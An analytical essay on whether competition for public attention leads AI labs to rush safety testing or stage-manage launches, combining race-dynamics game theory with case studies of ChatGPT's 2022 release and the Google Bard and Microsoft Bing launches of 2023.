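# Does competition for public attention push AI labs to rush or stage-manage model releases?

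## How launch dates are set and how publicity could cut testing short

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI models. These labs compete for revenue, investment and a technical lead. They also compete for attention, which includes news coverage, public interest and high places on leaderboards (public rankings of models by test scores or users' votes). A launch is a lab's best chance to win attention, and launches tend to come close together. *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026), a newsletter article published by The Business Index on 7 September, reports that all four companies released major models in the same week.

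A lab hurrying to answer a rival might not fully test whether its model is dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, states that when competitors announce breakthroughs, other labs feel pressure to respond with their own releases, "often cutting short planned safety evaluations". For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks. "Competitive dynamics", defined as racing that makes unsafe releases more likely, tied for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings are expert opinion, and because the definition covers racing for any strategic or economic advantage, they are weak evidence about publicity in particular.

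On the evidence so far, competition for attention sometimes moves launch dates and sometimes leads labs to embellish what they show. There is less evidence that it shortens safety testing. Staff and outside testers have said that launch dates put their work under time pressure, but a launch that attracts publicity usually also promises money and technical prestige, so it is rarely possible to attribute the pressure to publicity alone. Labs have also held models back. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model named Astra, possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

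### From a trained model to a launch

Training on a very large body of text produces a model that can predict text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it further on examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. This stage, called post-training, produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints. Safety testers may start on an earlier checkpoint than the one users get, and the two may behave differently.

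Practice varies between labs. OpenAI describes its own process in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Before deployment, a model goes through internal tests that measure rough proxies for dangerous ability, such as skill at cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Because these tests can rule out a dangerous level of ability but cannot establish one, OpenAI also draws on slower kinds of evidence. These include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm or break its rules, and work by external evaluators, which are organisations outside the lab such as the nonprofit METR or the UK AI Security Institute. The external work is optional, as the framework says only that OpenAI "may" ask for it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that began in November 2026 with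 assessors from METR and three other organisations.

A deadline would probably most affect the tests that take longest. A lab can rerun an automated suite on each new checkpoint with little staff time, but red-teamers and external evaluators need days or weeks with a near-final model.

The model then needs sign-off. A lab's safety framework is its published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of risk requires. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, top leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI explained when it revised the framework that the group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. The executives who answer to investors and the press for a launch date therefore also make the final decision on whether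 the testing is good enough.

Test results are supposed to be able to change the release plan. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that evaluations before deployment inform both the conditions of release and the design of safeguards. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the higher of its two thresholds, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out the stronger safeguards that this required. Such changes take time, so a test that ends on launch day can inform little more than the release documents.

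A system card is a report on a model's safety tests and known risks that a lab publishes when the model launches (Google calls it a model card). A launch consists of an announcement, when the lab shows or describes the model, and a release, when people outside the lab can use it. The release may come months after the announcement, though news reports often treat the two as one event. Some labs release a model gradually, first to a few users and then to more, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit early access to "trusted partners" so that there was time to assess the model's capabilities, and that the public release followed on 9 July.

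Labs also use models before releasing them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safety measures for research, internal use and public use. Holding back a public launch therefore protects the public from misuse of the model but does not address what the model might do inside the lab.

The testing window is the time between testers getting a near-final model and its release. Reported windows range from months to days, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no minimum. The length also depends on which version of the model the lab counts from. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes requiring a fixed period of testing even before internal use. It offers three possible starting points: the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough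 to the version the lab deploys. A lab that counts from its first checkpoint can report a long window even if nobody outside the lab saw the final model until the last few days.

### Moved dates, shortened tests and dressed-up presentations

Suppose a lab finishes its safety tests on the 1st of the month and plans to launch on the 20th. If a rival's news leads it to launch on the 10th instead, the marketing team has ten fewer days to prepare, but the testing isn't cut short because it was already finished.

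Now suppose the tests would have run until the 18th. If the lab launches on the 10th, testers stop early, drop some tests or never see the final version. This case matters most for safety. A lab can also cut testing short without changing the launch date, if the finished model reaches testers late and nobody is willing to postpone.

A lab stage-manages a release when it arranges a demonstration, benchmark table or leaderboard entry to look more impressive than what users will get. This misleads people about what the model can do, but it doesn't necessarily affect the release date or the testing. It might even ease some of the pressure, since a lab that gets publicity from a polished announcement can finish testing afterwards, though naming a release date in the announcement creates a deadline.

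News reports often use the word "rushed" for a changed launch date, shortened testing or a stage-managed presentation, although each needs its own evidence. Public timestamps show when a model launched, but only internal plans, or people who saw them, can show that the date changed. Evidence about testing comes mainly from testers and system cards. Anyone can check the presentation by comparing the demonstration with the product.

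Attention is also only one of several motives that would make a lab behave this way:

- Revenue. A business choosing a supplier may sign with whichever lab has the best model this month.
- Fundraising. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a flagship model and filed to sell shares to the public within the same fortnight of June 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*.
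- Technical lead. Early users supply feedback that helps with the next model. A rival's release can also bear on a lab's safety rules directly: OpenAI's framework, as Fortune (2025) reported, includes the line "we may adjust our requirements" for the case where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
- Staff morale. Researchers who have spent a year on a model want to see it in use. Staff can pull the other way too. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared that some unreleased models were too unsafe to release.

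Besides these motives, chance can also explain close launch dates. With several labs each releasing several models a year, some launches will fall close together even if no lab is reacting to another. When one lab does react to another by launching on the same day, at most one of the two launches was hurried, and neither was if the reacting lab already had a finished model waiting.

To judge any one launch, then, an observer needs answers to four questions.

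1. Was there a rival trigger? The rival's launch, announcement or scheduled event has to be close in time, and the lab has to have known or suspected that it was coming.
2. Did the date move? This takes evidence of an earlier plan. Two dates side by side on a calendar are not enough.
3. Did the lab shorten the testing? The comparison can be with its own plan, with its earlier models or with the time that testers asked for.
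4. Did harm or a missed flaw follow? A bad outcome does not prove that the testing was too short, since long testing misses things as well, and a quiet launch may just be luck.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Most of the theory on why racing could erode safety starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, interprets capability as how quickly a team could develop the technology if it took no precautions. Safety slows a team down, so its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

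The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* times *e*. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in that case it now carries an extra ε risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). This is the equilibrium level of safety, where no team gains by changing its own level alone. The probability of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or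 zero once *µ* reaches *en*.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a level of precaution *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to the maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows every capability, the leader's choice depends on its lead Δ over the second team. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1, and so takes almost no precautions when the second team is close behind.

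The table illustrates these formulas with *µ* set to 1, which means a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as it would by going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Probability of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
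| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger throughout the table. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception: when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. Later work on market structure fits the general rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its fixed pool of resources towards speed.

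The risk is always lowest when no team knows about itself or the others. Whether it is safer for teams to know about every team or only about themselves depends on enmity. At half enmity, knowing about every team is safer, as the table shows. But with *µ* at 2 and full enmity, two teams run a 42% risk when each knows about both and a 33% risk when each knows only about itself.

The model does not include publicity, but publicity could plausibly affect two of its quantities. Coverage that goes mostly to the winner makes second place worse, which resembles a rise in *e*. Labs also learn from announcements and leaderboards how close their rivals are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines when such knowledge does harm. It studies states rather than companies and drops the assumption that the highest score always wins.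 Instead, a higher score improves the odds by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. Open knowledge is generally less risky than private knowledge, because some rivals discover that they are far apart and ease off. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a small lead decides the outcome and rivals who find themselves close cut safety to get ahead. The contest for attention resembles that exception if a leaderboard's top place gets nearly all the coverage, but not if reporters write about the top five models.

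The race that Armstrong and colleagues describe is also only loosely like product launches, because it has one winner, one choice of safety level and one possible disaster. Labs launch repeatedly, and the loser of one round still releases its model.

### An illustration with two labs

A smaller example, with invented numbers, more closely resembles a launch. Two labs have models that are nearly ready. Each can launch early, before testing is complete, or wait until testing is finished. The first to launch gets 10 units of attention and the second gets 2; if they launch together, each gets 6. A lab that launches early takes a penalty *c*, which is its own expected losses from embarrassing failures, repairs, fines and mistrustful customers.

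| What a lab gets | Rival launches early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Launch early | 6 − *c* | 10 − *c* |
| Wait | 2 | 6 |

Launching early raises a lab's attention from 2 to 6 if the rival also launches early, and from 6 to 10 if the rival waits. The gain is 4 either way, so a lab does better to launch early if *c* is below 4 and to wait if *c* is above 4. With *c* at 3, both labs launch early and get 3 each, though each would get 6 if both waited. Launching early doesn't increase total attention, which is 12 in every case.

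The threshold of 4 is half the gap between first and second prize. If the press gave 7 units to the first lab and 5 to the second, the threshold would fall to 1, and even a modest loss from rushing would make both labs wait. Harm to the public counts in this calculation only if liability, regulation or reputation turns it into a loss for the lab.

Suppose any early launch, by one lab or both, leads to a scandal in which each lab loses *D*. When the rival is launching early anyway, a lab loses *D* whatever it does, so *D* doesn't affect its choice. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a theory on this cancellation and concludes that in a winner-takes-all race to human-level AI, even an enormous shared catastrophe does not deter early deployment. In the two-lab example, that conclusion holds only when the rival launches early. With *c* at 1 and *D* at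 5, a lab whose rival waits gets 4 by launching early and 6 by waiting. If the rival launches early, the lab gets 0 by launching early and −3 by waiting, so each lab does best by doing what the other does.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. In the paper's model, two firms keep advancing a technology that may destroy the profits of both. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and the risk comes to outweigh the profit from continuing, both stop in time. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, they may race until disaster. This is a problem for launches because hardly anyone outside a lab can see how long it tested beforehand, even though the launch itself is public.

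The two-lab example leaves out repeated play. A lab that launches early can expect its rival to do the same at every later launch. If each lab values the next launch at a fraction δ of the present one, this threat is enough to keep both waiting when δ is at least 1 − *c*/4. That threshold is 0.75 when *c* is 1 and 0.25 when *c* is 3. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a richer game in which firms adjust their speed continuously. In that game, when the hazard is small, no equilibrium of the kind it studies keeps both firms permanently at a safe pace.

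The example also does not reward a better product. If the lab that waits has an improved model to show and gets 5 units instead of 2 for coming second, it should hurry against an early rival only when *c* is below 1. Real labs also do not know *c* beforehand, since it depends on flaws that the unfinished tests might have found. And people may not weigh the trade-offs this calmly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that trailing in the race pushed human players towards the unsafe option.

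## ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022, earlier than it had planned, partly because it feared a rival would launch first. Its staff expected few people to notice. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, and other companies saw from this how much they could gain from a launch.

### The decision to launch

In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI had a new model, GPT-4, nearly ready after months of testing. Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, reported that the company planned to release it in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November, an executive instead told employees to release a chatbot within two weeks. Thirteen days later, the company released ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, an improved version of a model from 2020.

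Roose's sources, who had inside knowledge of OpenAI, gave two reasons for the change. Some executives worried that rivals might upstage the company by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They also thought public feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. OpenAI declined to comment. In The Atlantic in November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel identified the rival as Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. OpenAI had heard that Anthropic was developing its own chatbot. Hao returned to the episode in her book *Empire of AI* (2025).

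Employees who spoke on the record emphasized other factors. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), several of them said the team had considered waiting for GPT-4, or at least for something more polished, because other companies' half-finished bots had failed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, cast the deciding vote for an early release. Sam Altman, the chief executive, supported him, and both believed it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

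Forbes gave a third explanation in February 2023, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. It reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. The company reversed course in November, after those tools failed to catch on with its own staff and while products such as the image generator Stable Diffusion were increasing interest in AI.

All three explanations could be true. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022, so the rumour about Anthropic doesn't explain why the product existed, but it could explain the deadline. Neither a wish for feedback nor the failure of other tools required a launch before the end of the month. The evidence for the rumour comes from anonymous insiders, which is a weakness, but reporters at two publications heard that OpenAI was worried about a rival. The employees who gave other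 reasons spoke for OpenAI, which had little to gain from saying it had hurried.

OpenAI moved the release date, at least in the sense that it released a chatbot before GPT-4 instead of with it. The date was also less fixed than an order to launch within two weeks suggests. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on the OpenAI Podcast that there was "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch at all.

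### Two weeks of testing

Christina Kim, a researcher on the project, told The Verge that when Schulman made the final call, much of the system existed but nobody had tested its security vulnerabilities. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the next two weeks red-teaming. It therefore had about 13 days to test the finished chatbot.

That is short, but it isn't clear that OpenAI cut anything. None of the accounts mentions an earlier, longer testing plan for this product. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, was also more familiar than the chatbot, because programmers had been able to build on it since March 2022. About 50 friends and relatives of the team had tried the prototype, and Nick Turley, who led the product, emailed each of them every day to ask how it was going.

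Problems appeared soon after the launch. Users found ways around some of the safety features, the chatbot stated falsehoods with confidence, and many schools banned it because students were using it to cheat. Haste does not fully explain these problems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT knowing about some of its flaws, and warned in its launch post that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions or show bias, and that its filter for unsafe content would make mistakes. Some problems would have remained even after a much longer delay, since The Verge found two years later that ChatGPT was still not factually reliable. More red-teaming might have blocked some of the ways around the safeguards, though nobody can say how many.

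The Atlantic also reported that many employees outside the project, "including those in safety functions", did not realise that ChatGPT had launched (quoted in Willison, 2023), so they could hardly have objected to the launch date. At least one safety researcher was involved, however. Jan Leike, who then led the team working on making AI do what its users want, helped to build ChatGPT and was one of four people interviewed for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*.

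### A launch that nobody expected to matter

The Atlantic also reported that some employees started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. In The Verge's slightly different account, most guesses in an internal poll fell between 10,000 and 50,000, and colleagues called a suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. In both accounts, the staff greatly underestimated the response.

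OpenAI's team had reasons for its low expectations of ChatGPT. The company's earlier chatbot demonstration had attracted almost no interest. Meta's BlenderBot chatbot had flopped, and Meta had just withdrawn another system, Galactica, after three days because of its false answers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, Business Insider reported.

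OpenAI presented the launch modestly. Internally, the company described it as a "low-key research preview", and managers told staff not to call it a product launch, according to a 2025 Atlantic article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. Altman's announcement presented it as an early demo with many limitations. This was the opposite of stage-managing, since OpenAI claimed less for ChatGPT than users later found in it. When Brockman tweeted in December that ChatGPT had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet, according to Roose. Altman worried that too much hype could provoke regulators and inflate expectations for later models.

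The 2025 Atlantic article says that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market and to see how ordinary people would use the technology. Being first seems to have mattered more to him than getting publicity, and a company seeking headlines would probably have behaved differently.

Attention may still have mattered indirectly. If OpenAI expected GPT-4 to be its major public launch, a rival's chatbot in December could have drawn attention away from it. Roose's use of the word "upstage" for the executives' worry suggests something like this. But this is an inference, and the sources do not describe how the executives weighed publicity against users, feedback or technical standing.

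The low expectations also made it easier to hurry. A team that expects 50,000 users expects to lose little by launching early, so the penalty *c* from the example with two labs would have looked small. If OpenAI had foreseen millions of users, it would have had more to gain from speed but also more reason to test. Turley told The Verge that if he had known how big ChatGPT would be, he would not have wanted to launch it just before a holiday.

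### What the board knew

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI in 2022. Its job included overseeing the chief executive, Sam Altman. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who sat on the board, said in a May 2024 podcast that it had no advance notice of the launch. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Toner was not a neutral witness, because she had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and left the board when he returned. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that he was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues" (South China Morning Post, *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*). His reply, as quoted there, did not dispute her claim about ChatGPT.

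Others defended the company, arguing that a minor preview did not need the board's attention. Andrew Mayne, who hosts OpenAI's podcast, pointed out that the base model had been available to programmers for months. On this view, the board had missed only a new interface on an old model, and the omission seemed serious only after ChatGPT became famous.

Two former directors have since testified about this under oath, both in May 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Toner repeated her account in a recorded deposition, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported. Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, noted that Toner had found out from screenshots and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being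 poorly informed. Toner said this led her to believe that Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company.

Shivon Zilis, who was on the board with her, remembered a stronger reaction. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, which gave her an interest in the case. The jury sided with OpenAI, but the case was about the company's structure and mission, so the verdict does not settle what the board knew.

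Toner and Zilis agree that the board did not know beforehand, and none of the company's replies quoted here contradicts them. Whether it should have known is less clear. The argument that this was only a minor preview is reasonable given how few users OpenAI expected, but weaker given why the company was in a hurry. California Insider's *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* quotes Zilis recalling "a lot of discussions" about how to avoid setting off an arms race. Bringing a launch forward because of a rumour about a competitor falls within that subject, however few people were likely to use the product. Because the board had not heard about the launch, it could not ask for a delay or more testing.

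### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

The rumour about Anthropic was half right, because the company had a chatbot, an early version of Claude, but had decided not to release it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in a podcast in February 2026 that the company feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time for safety work. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, after ChatGPT came out.

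Toner and two co-authors analysed this choice in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper published in October 2023 by CSET, the Georgetown research centre where she worked. The paper asks how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable, given that anyone can claim to be careful. Its answer is the costly signal, a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it fails to follow through. The authors describe four kinds:

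- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, as when a developer builds expensive testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, for example through continuing checks on a system.
- Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can earn them back over time. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is one example.

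*Decoding Intentions* counts Anthropic's delay as an installment cost, because the company kept losing potential business while it held Claude back. The paper argues that, by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". That phrase mainly criticizes how other companies responded to ChatGPT, though it also reflects poorly on OpenAI. Altman was furious about the paper, and Toner says that he then lied to other directors to try to force her off the board. The board was already discussing whether to dismiss him.

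The paper's reading is plausible as a description of Anthropic's motives, but it has a problem as an account of a signal. OpenAI, the competitor that most needed to receive the signal, seems to have received the opposite one. Its leaders apparently heard that Anthropic had a chatbot, but not that Anthropic meant to hold it back. This resembles the slow-travelling news in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A public promise from Anthropic in 2022 not to launch first might have reassured OpenAI, but every other company would also have learned that it could launch before Anthropic.

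Anthropic also could not have known what it would lose by holding back. Before ChatGPT, the public record on chatbots consisted largely of failures, and an early Claude might have failed too. Amodei's account of what Anthropic lost depends on hindsight, and his company benefits from a reputation for caution. Anthropic has since narrowed its promise to hold back a dangerous model. Under a policy revised in February 2026, it promises to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

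### What the launch earned

Two months after the launch, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to Roose's sources. A figure of 100 million users circulated widely, but Willison thought it less reliable because it came from an outside firm that estimates web traffic. Even by the lower figure, ChatGPT had grown far faster than Instagram, which took almost a year to reach 10 million users.

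ChatGPT lost money at first, but revenue and investment followed. Each conversation cost OpenAI a few cents in computing, probably millions of dollars a week in total. In early 2023 the company introduced a $20 monthly subscription and reached a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. That deal was not due to ChatGPT alone, since Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in 2019. By the end of 2023 OpenAI was in talks that would value it at $86 billion, OODA Loop noted. By March 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, according to BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026). Altman testified at the Musk trial that OpenAI had raised about $175 billion in all. He described 2023 as the start of the turning point, when it became clear that the company would need far more computing power.

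Other businesses also benefited from this enthusiasm. When the media company BuzzFeed announced that it would use OpenAI's technology to write lists and quizzes, its share price more than doubled.

Competitors could draw two lessons from ChatGPT. One was that they should release quickly, since OpenAI had won an enormous audience with an older model and two weeks of preparation. Rivals' complaint that the technology was not especially new supported this lesson, because a technical lead was evidently not enough if somebody else reached the public first. The other lesson was that people wanted a chatbot that was free, easy to use and reasonably good. The second fits the facts better, because Meta had released BlenderBot months before ChatGPT and gained little from being early.

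*ChatGPT turns 1 today* (Capelouto, 2023) described an "arms race" among the technology giants to release competitors to ChatGPT. Google declared a code red, an order to drop other work and respond to a competitive threat, and fast-tracked many of its AI products. By February 2023, both Google and Microsoft were ready to show the public their responses.

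## Google Bard and Microsoft's new Bing, February 2023

Google announced a chatbot called Bard on Monday 6 February 2023. The next day, Microsoft showed the press a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Google probably timed its announcement to get ahead of Microsoft's publicity, but this affected only the announcement, since the public could not use Bard for another six weeks. There is less evidence that either company cut testing short. Employees and early users had found serious flaws in both chatbots before launch. Google's leaders went ahead over their reviewers' objections, and Microsoft overlooked complaints from India.

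| Date | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Declares a code red over ChatGPT | |
| 2 February 2023 | | Invites a journalist to a briefing on 7 February |
| 6 February | Announces Bard | |
| 7 February | | Shows the new Bing |
| 8 February | Holds an event in Paris; Reuters reports an error in a Bard advertisement; parent company Alphabet loses about $100 billion in value | |
| Mid-February | | Limits the length of conversations after hostile replies make the news |
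| 22 February | | Extends the chatbot to phones |
| 14 March | | Confirms that Bing's chatbot runs on GPT-4 |
| 21 March | Opens Bard to some users | |

### Google's code red

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020, three years before Bard, but judged it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. After ChatGPT, Google's leaders accepted more risk. Hemmadi (2022), in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*, reported on 21 December that they had declared a code red. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wanted a range of AI products ready immediately, and the company's whole agenda changed within nine days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023).

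Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who discussed the safety of Google's products. Jen Gennai directed the Responsible Innovation group, which was supposed to uphold the company's AI principles. She attended the meeting and described it to her staff in a recording that the Times reviewed. She paraphrased Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She also said that some executives had promised to maintain safety standards.

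Google scores its products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for the public. At a meeting in December, Gennai suggested that some required scores might have to fall. Child safety would stay at 100%, but on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch. Her remarks appear in Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation that drew on 18 current and former workers and internal documents. They are unusually direct evidence that a rival's success led a company to consider lowering its standards for release. They don't show what Bard scored, or whether Google formally adopted the lower figure.

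The code red was mainly about revenue. People who could get direct answers from a chatbot might stop using Google's search engine, which brought in most of its money. That threat gave Google a reason to hurry over the following months, but it doesn't explain why Google announced Bard on the Monday it did.

### Announcing Bard a day early

Google had plenty of warning about Microsoft's plans. The trade publication Search Engine Land recounts in *Alternative facts?* that it reported as early as 4 January that Microsoft would add ChatGPT features to Bing. On 2 February, Microsoft invited one of the publication's journalists to an exclusive briefing on 7 February, which it did not plan to livestream. The briefing soon grew into a special press event. Danny Goodwin, the publication's editorial director, attributed the change to Google suddenly having its own news to share with reporters. Google's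 news came out less than 24 hours before Microsoft's event.

Pichai's blog post called Bard an "experimental conversational AI service" (Fortune, 2023), and at first only selected testers could use it. Microsoft had a working product to show. A Fortune reporter (2023) asked the new Bing for a three-day New Orleans itinerary and was impressed when it added travel times on request, though some of its other answers seemed gimmicky.

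An announcement without a product earns no revenue and produces no user feedback, but it can immediately bring news coverage and some reassurance for investors, who had seen Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI in January. Competition for attention is therefore the most likely reason Google chose that day. The evidence is circumstantial because it doesn't include an earlier schedule showing when Google had meant to announce Bard. However, a Google employee told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its AI projects and was "trying to respond super quickly".

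Elizabeth Reid, the Google vice president in charge of search, denied that the company had rushed Bard to beat Microsoft when she testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google. "I don't think you can make that conclusion," she said. She added that Microsoft's announcement had also contained errors and that the technology was very new. Goodwin did not believe her. Reid was right that a mistake is poor evidence of haste, since all chatbots of the time made mistakes. But her answer, as Goodwin quotes it, does not explain why Google made its announcement the day before Microsoft's event, with no product ready for the public.

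### The telescope error

On the day of the announcement, Google posted an advertisement on Twitter that showed Bard answering a question about the James Webb Space Telescope. Bard's answers included the false claim that the telescope had taken "the very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took the first such images in 2004, more than 17 years before the Webb telescope launched. Reuters noticed the error, the Australian Computer Society reported. A Google spokesperson replied that the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, and that outside testers would get access to Bard within days.

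Reuters published its story on Wednesday 8 February, when Google was also holding an event in Paris about its search products. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost $100 billion in market value. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) linked the fall to the mistake, as did many other reports. Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023) gave a fuller explanation, citing the error, a company event that "failed to dazzle", and investors' worry that Google was losing ground to Microsoft.

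We can't tell from one day's share price which of these causes made the shares fall. The advertisement had been public since Monday, Microsoft had shown its product on Tuesday, and the Reuters story and the Paris event both came on the day of the fall. The cause affects what other companies would learn from it. If investors were punishing a careless mistake, the loss belongs in the penalty *c* from the example with two labs, and it gave companies a reason to check their work. But the loss gave them a reason to hurry if investors were punishing Google for looking slower than Microsoft.

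### The disputed risk assessment of Bard

Google had six weeks to test Bard between announcing and releasing it. It asked employees to try the chatbot, and Bloomberg saw screenshots of their comments. One called Bard "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". An employee who asked how to land a plane found that Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. Another said its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in a message and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple facts.

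In March, two reviewers from Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation. The two investigations differ slightly about what happened next. Bloomberg's sources said that the reviewers concluded Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and that Gennai overruled them. The Times's sources said that the reviewers recommended blocking the release, and that Gennai removed this recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

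Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who had approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions". Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

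Gennai did not deny that the reviewers opposed the launch, and her rule that reviewers should not comment on whether to proceed would explain why their recommendation disappeared. Anonymous sources say she made the risks look smaller, but she says she added risks to the document. Resolving this disagreement would require comparing the two versions of the document.

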